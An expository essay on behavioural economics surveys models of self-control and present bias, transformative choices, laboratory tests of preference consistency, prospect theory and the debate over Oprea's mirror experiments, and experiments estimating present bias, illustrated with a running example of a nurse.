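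The coupon reverses this result. The naive person plans to wait for the best film but uses the coupon in the third week, when a film worth 8 now beats a future 13 that feels like 6.5. The sophisticated person expects to give in that week, so in the second week she would take the film worth 5, since a future 8 feels like only 4. Knowing this, she uses the coupon on the worst film straight away.

Sophisticated people may even act earlier than someone with no bias. In a third example, a person who would ideally write a paper on Saturday writes it on Friday, because she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday. This makes it hard to infer β from when people act, since someone who finishes early may be patient, or may be impatient and know it.

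### Who is in conflict with whom?

The β–δ model treats a person as a series of selves, one at each date, whose preferences can conflict. Some other models describe a conflict within a single moment, and others involve no conflict between selves.

Thomas Schelling, who named the subject "egonomics" in 1978, was interested in the tactics people use on themselves. He described a company dining room where staff had to order lunch by mid-morning, soon after breakfast, and could eat only what they had ordered. Other tactics include delay, clear-cut rules and deals with oneself. Schelling treated such tactics as moves in a contest between two selves with different aims. His account predicts that people will try to control their own later behaviour, but because it has no formula, it doesn't predict which self will win.

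In 1981, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin modelled this conflict as one between a "planner", who cares about the whole of life, and a series of "doers", who each care only about the present. Like the owner of a firm with unreliable managers, the planner can change the doers' incentives, for example through guilt, or restrict what they may do. Guilt is unpleasant, while rules take little effort once they are in place, so the model predicts that people will adopt crude rules such as "never touch the savings account". It therefore also predicts that a compulsory pension will raise people's total saving, because they won't fully offset it by saving less elsewhere.

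In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's 2006 dual-self model, a patient long-run self can change what the current short-run self wants, but loses some utility by doing so. In the earlier example of the nurse's task, the short-run self would gain 7 by skipping the task, and the long-run self would gain 1 by getting it done. If the loss from restraint is a tenth of what the short-run self gives up, it is 0.7, which is less than the gain of 1, so the nurse does the task. If it is a fifth, the loss is 1.4 and she skips it. When she decides a day ahead, today's short-run self gives up nothing, so restraint causes no loss and she chooses to do the task.

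This resembles β–δ until she faces two temptations at once. Suppose each further unit of restraint is harder than the last, so that giving up x lowers her utility by x²/100. The restraint needed for one task then lowers it by 0.49, and she does the task. Two tasks on the same day would lower it by 1.96, so she skips the second, which would add 1.47 to the loss for a gain of only 1. A β–δ nurse whose losses and gains add up across tasks would do both or neither.

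### One lapse as evidence about the rest

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without a separate planner. In his account, a person's successive selves bargain with each other, mainly through precedent. If the nurse skips today's task, she takes that as evidence that she will skip later ones too. So she is choosing whether to do the whole series of tasks or skip it.

Her decision can change if she takes today's choice as evidence of what she will do later, even though the value of each task stays the same. Today's task alone scores −1. From today's point of view, each later task is worth 0.75. If she believes that doing today's task means she will do two more, and that skipping it means she will do none, the total is −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, and she does today's task.

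This explains some behaviour that the other models do not. People with a rule against drinking may refuse a single glass that would do them no harm, and a single lapse may end years of restraint. They also look for exceptions that won't set a precedent, such as a birthday.

One objection is that a choice can be evidence about later choices without causing them, and a person who already knows her weaknesses learns nothing from one more lapse. Ainslie would reply that her later self looks at the record before deciding whether restraint is worth the effort, so today's choice changes what that self expects and therefore what she does. But this means that the belief "I always give in" can be as self-confirming as "I never give in". In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) accepts that his approach can't uniquely predict a person's choice from her past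 incentives. He also argues that β–δ curves have difficulty explaining how people resist a temptation while paying full attention to it. The sum above produces such resistance with β–δ weights, which suggests that the belief about precedent matters more than the shape of the curve.

### One preference that includes a dislike of temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, do without the warring selves. They start from a person's preferences over menus, meaning the sets of options she will face later. In ordinary utility theory a menu is as good as the best thing on it, so removing an option can never help. Gul and Pesendorfer let people prefer a smaller menu because an option may bother them even if they don't take it. The value of a menu A is

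U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in A. The function u ranks options when there is nothing to resist, and v measures how tempting they are. She picks the option with the highest u + v, and pays for any temptation she has passed up.

Suppose doing the task has u = 1 and v = 0, and skipping it has u = 0 and v = 0.4. With both on the menu, she does the task because its u + v is higher (1 versus 0.4), but resisting temptation reduces the menu's value by 0.4, to 0.6. A menu with only the task is worth 1. If skipping is far more tempting, say v = 3, she gives in, and the menu is worth 0, the same as a menu with only skipping.

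Her preferences are consistent over time. The menu changes between Monday's plan and Thursday's choice, but her judgments of how good it is to do the task with a temptation present, and how good it is without one, stay the same.

The model relies on an axiom called set betweenness, which says that combining two menus never gives a menu better than the better one or worse than the worse one. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, object that this rules out some behaviour that temptation can explain. Suppose the nurse wants to eat fruit but doesn't know whether she will crave crisps or chocolate tonight. A cupboard with fruit and crisps is risky only if she craves crisps, and one with fruit and chocolate only if she craves chocolate. A cupboard with all three is risky in both cases, so it may be worse than either.

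### Could any choices settle it?

People's final choices don't distinguish the temptation model from β–δ. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) show in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that their model can reproduce all the behaviour β–δ generates when the numbers of periods and options are finite.

In the example with v = 0.4, the nurse would pay to remove the option of skipping, even though she was going to do the task anyway. But as Ericson and Laibson point out, a person with β–δ preferences pays for a restriction only if it changes what she does. Seeing someone pay to remove an option she would have refused therefore looks decisive.

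*Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) shows that every ranking of menus allowed by Gul and Pesendorfer's model could also come from someone who resists without effort but is unsure whether tomorrow's temptation will be strong enough to make them give in. Suppose such a nurse values doing a task at 1 and giving in at 0. If she has a 60% chance of doing the task and a 40% chance of giving in, the menu with both options is worth 0.6 to her. It is worth the same to a nurse who always does the task but loses 0.4 to the effort of resisting. Preferences over menus therefore can't show whether someone wants to avoid the effort of resisting or the risk of giving in.

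We would also have to watch what she does when she keeps both options. If she skips the task on 40 days out of 100, the price she will pay to remove the temptation is consistent with her risk of lapsing. If she never skips it but will still pay, she must find resisting temptation unpleasant, unless she greatly underestimates her own reliability. The test is difficult because it requires prices, repeated choices and a measure of how she expects to behave. Some people may also enjoy resisting, and would pay to keep the temptation.

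Even a clean result would only distinguish costly restraint from plain present bias. The simple dual-self model also includes a cost of restraint, and its predictions are very close to those of the temptation model. Fudenberg and Levine say their two selves can be read as two subsystems of a single self. Ericson and Laibson go further and treat the consistency of preferences as a property of a model, one that binding choices can't reveal. They suggest asking people what they would like to choose in a given future situation, and making clear that the answer won't bind them.

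So Gul and Pesendorfer keep a single utility function, but they define it over menus as well as the choices made from them, and it contains two conflicting rankings, u and v. Whether to call this one preference or two is largely a choice of terminology. The model is useful for prediction only if the same u and v still fit the person's choices next month.

### Choices that change the chooser

All these models leave open which self's view should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the long-run view, the one a person would take on an imaginary day zero, when nothing is immediate and she weighs all later days equally. This is reasonable for the films, since it overrules only each self's wish to favour her own day. Strotz was less confident. He regarded a person over time as "an infinity of individuals", so choosing between them raises the same difficulties as comparing the welfare of different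 people. In practice, he would let people bind themselves if the restriction began a couple of years later, so that no immediate pleasure could distort the decision.

Day zero doesn't help if the choice changes what the person cares about. In 2006 the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described "big decisions", such as marrying, emigrating or having a child. These change a person's core beliefs and desires and can't be undone, and the person knows this when deciding. In one of her cases, a man hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring like his friends who had become parents. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. It is unclear whether to judge his decision by his earlier horror at becoming boring or by his later contentment.

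L. A. Paul raised another problem in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Some experiences teach people things that they can't learn in any other way, including what the experience is like. If the nurse has never had a child, she can't know how good or bad it will be for her, so she can't put a number on it. Having the child may also change the preferences she would use to judge it.

Suppose she now rates staying childless at 6 and having a child at 4. If she has the child, she will come to rate parenthood at 9 and her old life at 3. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. Either way, she will later think she chose well.

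One reply is that the nurse can treat other people's experience as evidence, since most parents who resembled her beforehand may be glad they had children. Paul answers that averages may not apply to her, and that a person who decides this way sets aside her own perspective on her life. The more serious difficulty is that, as Elizabeth Harman has argued, someone may be glad of a past choice because she now loves what came of it, even though another choice would have been better. Surveys would find contented people among both parents and non-parents, so the nurse could not tell from their contentment which choice would be better for her.

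Paul proposes that people should choose partly according to whether they want to discover who they would become. That gives the nurse a reason she can assess now. But she still has to weigh this curiosity against everything else, including the possibility of discovering something terrible.

Richard Pettigrew instead proposes, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that she take a weighted average of what her different selves want. With equal weights for her present and later selves, having a child scores (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5 and staying childless scores 6. But if one unit on the later self's scale is worth only half a unit on the present self's, having a child scores 4.25 and staying childless becomes the better choice. In Harsanyi's theorem, the person's overall preferences fix the weights, but here she has no overall preferences until someone decides which self's preferences should fill that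 role.

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that rational choice could settle such cases. She thought that people often avoid facing them by drifting, one small step at a time, into a life they never chose as a whole. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), views such small steps more favourably. A person who starts going to concerts because she wants to become someone who loves music already has a faint grasp of music's value, and acts in order to grasp it better. On this view, the earlier self has been working towards the later self's preferences all along, so they need not be foreign to her. The account fits an unplanned pregnancy less well than it fits the nurse who spent two decades becoming someone who covers for colleagues.

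## Laboratory choices: consistency, context and heuristics

Afriat's result about finite sets of choices lets experimenters test for a utility function without assuming its shape. In a typical test, a person divides a budget between two goods many times as prices change. Some utility function explains all her choices unless they contradict each other, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

### Near-consistency on a budget

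In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) gave this test to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each adult divided points between two accounts in 25 rounds, and the cost of a point in each account changed from round to round. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid out one of that round's two accounts, each with a 50% chance.

Suppose a player has 100 tokens to spend in each round. In one round, a point costs 1 token in the left account and 2 in the right, and she buys 20 points on the left and 40 on the right. In another, the prices are swapped, and she buys 40 on the left and 20 on the right. In each round she could have bought the other round's bundle for 80 tokens, so her choices contradict each other. Afriat's index is the fraction to which all her budgets would need to shrink for such contradictions to disappear. Her index is 0.80, because with 80 tokens she could only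 just have afforded the bundle she rejected. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a shortfall from 1 as overspending. On this interpretation, she behaves like someone who has a utility function but spends more than she needs to for the satisfaction she gets.

The Dutch adults averaged 0.881. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though their 50 rounds gave them more chances to contradict themselves. This is about the most favourable laboratory evidence for a single utility function.

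However, a person can pass the test by maximising any utility function, even a foolish one. Someone who puts every point in the left account scores 1, although she often pays more per point for an account that is no likelier to pay out. To detect such choices, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the accounts were swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. A person who always splits her points evenly also scores 1, so a perfect score doesn't show whether she is maximising something or following a simple rule.

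The index also seemed to be related to outcomes outside the laboratory, as people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. But Nitsch (2022) found, with data from over 1,600 participants, that such scores have only moderate to poor reliability, mainly because people differ so little from one another. This weakens the evidence for a link with wealth more than the evidence that people are fairly consistent.

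All 25 decisions had the same form, though, and the subjects made them in one sitting. People are much less consistent when the form of the question changes.

### Choosing, pricing and added options

One bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. Another gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet over the riskier one, but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, called preference reversal, in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

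The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They suspected, among other things, that subjects had too little reason to think carefully. But in 1979 they reported that reversals persisted when people played for real money.

A reversal needn't mean that the person's preferences are circular. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also had people choose between each bet and a sure sum, which showed whether their choices formed a cycle or their prices didn't match their choices. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cycles, while about two thirds came from overpricing the risky bet, probably because people naming a sum in dollars give too much weight to the $16. So people may have a stable ranking of the bets, but an economist who saw only their prices would get that ranking wrong.

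Adding an option can also change people's choices. Suppose the nurse is comparing a flat at £900 a month with a 60-minute commute and one at £980 with a 30-minute commute. A third then comes up at £1,000 with a 35-minute commute. It is worse than the £980 flat in both respects, so it should not affect the choice between the other two. Yet Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that a decoy like this makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Another effect favours the middle of the range. Itamar Simonson and Tversky found that people split evenly between a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, but when a third, expensive camera was available, more than half took the mid-priced one.

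The camera result could arise without any change in the shopper's utility function. If she knows little about cameras, she may learn from the range on offer what an ordinary buyer needs, which changes her beliefs. This explanation works less well for the decoy, which gives her almost no information about flats. However, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the decoy effect appears when people compare numbers in a table and mostly disappears when they see or taste the products. It may therefore influence someone reading rental listings but have little effect on someone walking through the flats.

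### A rule that goes round in circles

Suppose the nurse's rule for choosing between two flats is to take the cheaper one, or the one with the shorter commute if the rents differ by less than £50.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 60 minutes |
| B | £940 | 45 minutes |
| C | £980 | 30 minutes |

A and B differ by £40, so she prefers B for its shorter commute. B and C also differ by £40, so she prefers C to B. But A and C differ by £80, so she prefers A to C. Each step is sensible, since £40 seems too little to matter, but the small differences add up, and her preferences form a cycle that no set of three numbers can represent.

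The rule doesn't determine which of the three flats she should choose. If she compares two and then compares the winner with the third, she always ends up with the flat she considered last. A letting agent who knew her rule could get her to rent any of the three by choosing the order of the viewings.

Tversky designed an experiment in 1969 to provoke this kind of rule. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4, with the prize falling by 25 cents and the probability rising by 1/24 at each step. He showed the probabilities as shaded parts of a disc, so that neighbouring probabilities were hard to tell apart. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the higher probability when comparing the two at the ends. From 18 Harvard students he selected eight who had shown signs of doing this, and had them choose between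 each pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to choose in a cycle.

People don't make the same choice all 20 times, however, so the analysis depends on how a cycle is defined. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that, with a suitable statistical test, only one of Tversky's eight students departed significantly from transitivity. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober allowed a person's ranking to vary from one moment to the next, as long as it was transitive at each moment, and asked what pattern of choices this would rule out.

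The flats illustrate their test. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "B over A", "C over B" and "A over C". So even if the nurse's ranking varies, the proportions of times she makes these three choices can't add up to more than 2. If she made each choice 90% of the time, the total would be 2.7, which no mixture of transitive rankings could explain. If she made each choice 60% of the time, her majority choices would still form a cycle, but the total would be 1.8, which is within the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues tested 18 people on updated versions of Tversky's gambles and found that transitive rankings could explain nearly all the data.

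Michael Birnbaum objected that someone who sometimes follows a circular rule and sometimes its reverse would also pass a test based on proportions. Even without that objection, the result gives limited support to a single utility function. It suggests that people rarely have circular preferences at any one moment, but this interpretation allows their ranking to change between trials.

### Deciding with part of the information

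The nurse's rule for flats is a heuristic, a simple decision rule that uses only part of the available information. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that people have to rely on such rules because they can't find and evaluate every option. In one, which he later called satisficing, a person decides what would be good enough, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that qualifies. If she finds none for a while, she lowers her standard. Suppose the nurse wants a rent of at most £1,000 and a commute of at most 50 minutes. Flat A fails but B and C both qualify, so she takes whichever of them she sees first. If she always saw B first, an economist could explain her choices with a utility function that puts B above C, but that function would predict the wrong choice if the agent showed her C first.

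In 1972 Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a rule for choosing among several options. The person picks a feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left. Suppose a nurse cares equally about being near the hospital and having a garden. A town flat has only the first and a suburban flat only the second, so she chooses each half the time. If an almost identical suburban flat becomes available, the garden still has a 1/2 chance of being picked first, so the town flat keeps its 1/2 and the suburban flats get 1/4 each. If she instead gave all three flats equal utility plus independent random error, each would get 1/3. Elimination by aspects therefore explains why a new option mostly takes choices from options similar to it. It can't explain the decoy effect, because under this rule a new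 option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

Other rules don't need a fixed scale for rent or commuting time. Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006 that people judge an amount by its rank among a few others that come to mind. If the nurse remembers rents of £850, £920, £960, £1,000 and £1,100, then £940 is lower than three of the five and scores 0.6. After a day of looking at listings in an expensive district, the nurse might remember five higher rents, and £940 would score 1. Walasek and Brown argue that people must rely on ranks because different values share no common scale. The 2006 theory also explains why an extra pound matters less to people as sums get larger. People come across many small sums and few large ones, so an extra £10 passes many remembered amounts near £20 but hardly any near £2,000.

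### How well simple rules predict

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that simple rules are often better than complicated ones, as well as easier to use. His best-known example is "take-the-best", which he and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. She starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either city is the national capital. If one is, she names that city and ignores everything else. If neither is, she goes to the next clue, perhaps whether each city has a team in the top football division, and continues until a clue distinguishes the two.

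Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which weighs all the clues together, on 20 real data sets covering subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. On the data used to set up each method, regression was right in 77% of pairs and take-the-best in 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%. Because the samples were small, regression had fitted chance patterns in them.

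This advantage has limits. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best can be derived as an extreme case of a regression that limits the influence of its data, and that less extreme versions, which use all the clues, usually predict better. The contest also had right answers, because one city is larger than the other. It shows that people could do well by following the rule, but it doesn't show whether they follow it. In 2003, Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks found that only about a third of their participants searched, stopped and decided as take-the-best requires.

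To predict which flat the nurse will choose, we would also need to know which rule she will use. If we may pick a different heuristic for each decision after seeing it, we can explain nearly any choice, just as we could by picking a new preference ordering for each menu. Heuristics are a viable alternative to a utility function only when we can predict which rule she will use, for example if she satisfices when short of time and compares carefully when she isn't.

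### Gambles and prospect theory

The best-known violations of the independence axiom come from choices between gambles. Suppose a person can have $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30. Then suppose all the probabilities fall to a fifth of what they were, leaving a 20% chance of $23 or a 16% chance of $30. The second choice is the same as an 80% chance of nothing and a 20% chance of facing the first choice, so independence requires her to choose the same way both times. Many people take the sure $23 but then prefer the 16% chance of $30, which is called the common ratio effect. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people took the sure sum in about three quarters of such choices, and chose the smaller, likelier sum about 15 percentage points less often once all the probabilities had fallen.

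Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to explain patterns like this. In its simplest form, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ w(p) v(x),

where x is a gain or loss from some reference point, v is its subjective value and w is the weight given to its probability p. The reference point is often what the person has now, but it can also be a target, such as the daily earnings that a taxi driver aims for. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

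With the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a 10% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.19 and a 90% chance about 0.71. A 10% chance of $25 is then worth about $3.70, more than its average payoff of $2.50, and a 90% chance is worth about $17, less than its average payoff of $22.50. The theory therefore predicts that people will seek risk when a gain is unlikely and avoid it when a gain is likely. It predicts the reverse for losses, and psychologists call these four predictions the fourfold pattern. The theory also explains the common ratio effect. Reducing a probability by a fifth cuts its weight by about 39% when it falls from 100% to 80%, but by only about 10% when it falls from 20% to 16%.

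These findings are easy to reproduce. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), researchers put the original questions to more than 4,000 people in 19 countries and found the same pattern of answers as in the original study for nearly every question. The reference point can also depend on wording. People choose a sure option more often when they read how many of 600 patients it will save than when they read how many will die. Critics suspected that incomplete descriptions caused this, since "200 will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, found that the effect persists when the descriptions are complete.

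### Are these preferences or mistakes?

If people really care about certainty and losses in this way, a model of what they want has to include these concerns. If they are only bad at evaluating gambles, they may have a simpler utility function that their choices reflect imperfectly. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to distinguish these explanations by removing the risk.

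A lottery in this experiment was a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 in them and 10 empty. The subject received the contents of one box chosen at random. The lottery's "mirror" was the same set of boxes, but the subject received the average of all 100, which in this example was $22.50 for certain. Subjects valued each lottery and mirror by choosing between it and sure sums that rose in steps of $1. Risk preferences don't affect what a mirror is worth, so any answer far from $22.50 in this example was a mistake.

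Subjects made the same kinds of errors with mirrors as with lotteries, overvaluing the mirror of a 10% chance and undervaluing the mirror of a 90% chance. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly in one tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of subjects showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. Economists have raised the same possibility about choices over time.

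Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025 and attributed the results to subjects' confusion. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of the subjects made at least one error in the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median subject valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Of all subjects, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

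Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. The correct value for the mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the list of sums, so someone who picks a sum at random will usually go too high. For a 90% chance, the correct value is near the top, so a random pick will usually be too low. People who answer carelessly about lotteries probably do so about mirrors too, which would produce a correlation between the two sets of answers. The four authors state this point about the correlation explicitly in their revised abstract, which Wu posted in July in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (2025).

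Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach subjects the rules. Errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half as subjects got feedback, and only 10% of subjects consistently answered as though a mirror were a lottery. Subjects who made no errors still misvalued mirrors on average in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation with their lottery valuations remained about as strong.

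The averages don't settle the matter, because a minority of careless answers near the middle of the list would move the average in this direction without changing the median. But Oprea can accept that many answers were careless, since he counts low effort as one of the ways people respond to a complex task. The remaining dispute is whether people were as careless in the earlier experiments that made prospect theory famous. The much lower rate of incoherent answers in those experiments suggests that they were not.

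Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never said the patterns were rational, and they based them partly on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, which involves no risk. On this view, finding the same patterns without risk supports the theory. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, likewise says he wants to show what prospect theory describes, not replace it with complexity. So they agree the theory describes choices well. Oprea's evidence also bears on whether it describes what people want, but only if his subjects understood the mirrors.

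Bernheim and colleagues tested this with more than 4,000 subjects, using choices between two options instead of prices. They studied the common ratio effect and a general preference for the safer option. In their riskless tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but subjects had to work out that amount from a formula. In one version of the experiment, people took the safer option in 76% of the choices that included a sure sum. They took its counterpart in 64% of the matching riskless choices, although it was the better option in only half of them. This resembles Oprea's result, but when subjects first had to write down what each ticket would pay, the figures were 74% and 55%. Among riskless choices where subjects had recognised that there was no risk, the riskless figure was 53%, close to the correct 50%.

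A further 1,200 subjects saw identical pictures for both kinds of task, as in Oprea's design. A reminder that there was no risk lowered the riskless figure from 60% to 53% and barely changed the risky one. This is good evidence that confusion produces much of the resemblance between lotteries and mirrors, at least for these two patterns. It doesn't show that people choose well under risk. Subjects sometimes took the smaller payment even after writing down the payments correctly, and these cases made up about a quarter of errors in riskless tasks. Bernheim and colleagues expect such errors to be more common with real gambles, where nobody can check the answer.

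### Second thoughts

Another way to tell mistakes from preferences is to show people their inconsistent choices and let them revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked subjects which general rules, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could change the choices or give up the rule. Many subjects endorsed the rules and changed their choices to fit them.

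Later work is less favourable to the axioms. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people say they want to follow the rules, but found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes only for transitivity and for the rule that an added option should not affect the choice between the others. They found none for independence, or even for dominance, which forbids choosing a gamble when another is clearly better. Hardly anyone would defend choosing a clearly worse gamble, so some subjects probably didn't see what they had done wrong, as Bayle and colleagues suggest. The same may be true of independence, in which case keeping a choice doesn't show that a person stands by it.

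The answers also depend on how experimenters ask. In *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, subjects endorsed the axioms less often than Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had, and those who violated an axiom more often preferred to drop it and keep their choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts teaching people the axioms in the abstract with confronting them with their choices, and notes that both involve some "preaching". A subject who has just heard a rule explained may change her choice to please the experimenter.

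Suppose that, on reflection, the nurse gives up her circular rule for flats but still takes the sure $23 and then the 16% chance of $30. She could rank any finite list of gambles consistently, so she could have a utility function that records only their order. But no assignment of utilities to the sums of money would give the gambles expected utilities that match her choices.

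## Laboratory choices between sooner and later rewards

Someone who takes $40 now instead of $50 next month may be impatient, may doubt that the $50 will arrive, or may be bad at working out what a delayed sum is worth to her. As with risk, an odd pattern of choices can come from what people want or from how they answer. Some experimental designs separate these possibilities much better than others.

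### Questions about money

In the usual design, a subject says what sum today would be as good as $50 in a month, and then what sum in a month would be as good as $50 in two months. Both waits last a month, so a subject with a constant discount factor should give the same answer twice. If she says $42 and then $46, she looks present-biased. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger found in 2010 that about 45% of their subjects gave inconsistent answers, and that 80% of the inconsistencies were in the direction of present bias.

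In Halevy's terms this is a test of stationarity, because the subject answers both questions on the same day and the experiment doesn't observe whether she later changes her mind. Her lower first answer may also have other causes. She may not trust the experimenter to pay next month, or may not want the trouble of collecting the money. If the nurse can borrow at 2% a month, she should prefer $55 in a month to $50 today however impatient she is, because she could borrow $50 now and repay $51 next month. Her answers would then reflect the interest rates available to her rather than her impatience.

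James Andreoni and Sprenger introduced a more careful method in 2012, the convex time budget, in which subjects divide a sum between two dates. A subject might start with $20 on the later date and give up $1.25 of it for each dollar she takes on the earlier date, so she could take $4 early and $15 late. By varying the interest rate, economists can distinguish impatience from a dislike of very unequal payments. Andreoni and Sprenger used the same payment method on both dates and gave subjects a business card in case a payment failed to arrive. With these precautions, they found no present bias on average.

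### Deciding twice about the same work

A more direct test is to let people plan something they can't save or borrow, and then let them choose again when the day comes. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, did this with tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and paid $100 in the last week to everyone who completed the work, so subjects chose only when to do it. The two jobs were copying rows of blurred Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute.

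In the first week, subjects divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates, with at most 50 tasks in the second week. In the second week, they divided the tasks again without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then picked one decision for them to carry out, with a 90% chance that it was one made in the second week. Before choosing each time, they did ten tasks of each kind, so they knew how dull the work was and were equally tired of it on both occasions.

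Subjects choosing in advance assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier of two dates. When that date arrived, they cut this by about 9%, to 24.1. The same people also divided $20 between visits to the laboratory, where they got any immediate payment in cash. Their average β, which equals 1 when there is no present bias, was 0.89 for work and between 0.97 and 0.99 for money.

People might cut their work on the day because they are busier than they expected. To check this, Augenblick and colleagues let subjects decide, before a second round, whether the computer should favour their advance decisions or their later ones. When neither option cost anything, 59% favoured the advance decisions. In the first round these people had cut the day's work by 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the others. Someone who is busy at unpredictable times would want to stay flexible, so this is good evidence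 that some subjects knew they would be tempted and wanted to stop themselves from cutting work. Their desire for commitment was weak, since 91% of subjects chose flexibility if commitment cost 25 cents. The average cut saved only about two minutes of work that day, so there was little to gain from commitment.

The average effect was weaker in the second round, and over both rounds together the cut was about 6%. Subjects also differed widely. For work, 56% were biased towards the present and 29% were biased the other way. A subject's bias for money was almost uncorrelated with her bias for work (−0.05), although a cruder yes-or-no measure based on both rounds gave a correlation of 0.24.

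*Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2020) found a closer link between present bias for money and for food. The 697 low-income Chinese high school students in the experiment were strongly present-biased for both, and the two biases were moderately correlated. Their choices about money also predicted behaviour outside the experiment better than their choices about food did. Even if money is generally a poor measure of present bias, it may work better with teenagers who have little of it and can't easily borrow.

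### What the pooled estimates mean for a choice

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, combined 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. Their preferred averages were 0.98 for money and 0.88 for work. They also found signs that researchers were somewhat more likely to report present bias than its absence. When they corrected for this, the average for money stayed close to 1. For work, two of the three correction methods gave averages between 0.90 and 0.93, and the third gave 0.99. The evidence on work, which came from only nine studies, is therefore less secure than the 0.88 average suggests.

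Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) covered 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, they estimated it at 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Their average for work, which Reddinger (2025) gives as 0.82 in *Temptation*, fell between those for money and for rewards such as food.

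To see what these numbers mean, we can return to the nurse's task, which costs 7 units of effort and brings 8 units of benefit the next day. She always plans to do it, but on the day its value to her is −7 + 8β:

| Estimate | β | Value on the day | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, pooled | 0.94 | +0.5 | Does the task |
| Work, Berkeley experiment | 0.89 | +0.1 | Just does it |
| Work, pooled | 0.82 | −0.4 | Skips it |
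| Other rewards, pooled | 0.75 | −1.0 | Skips it |

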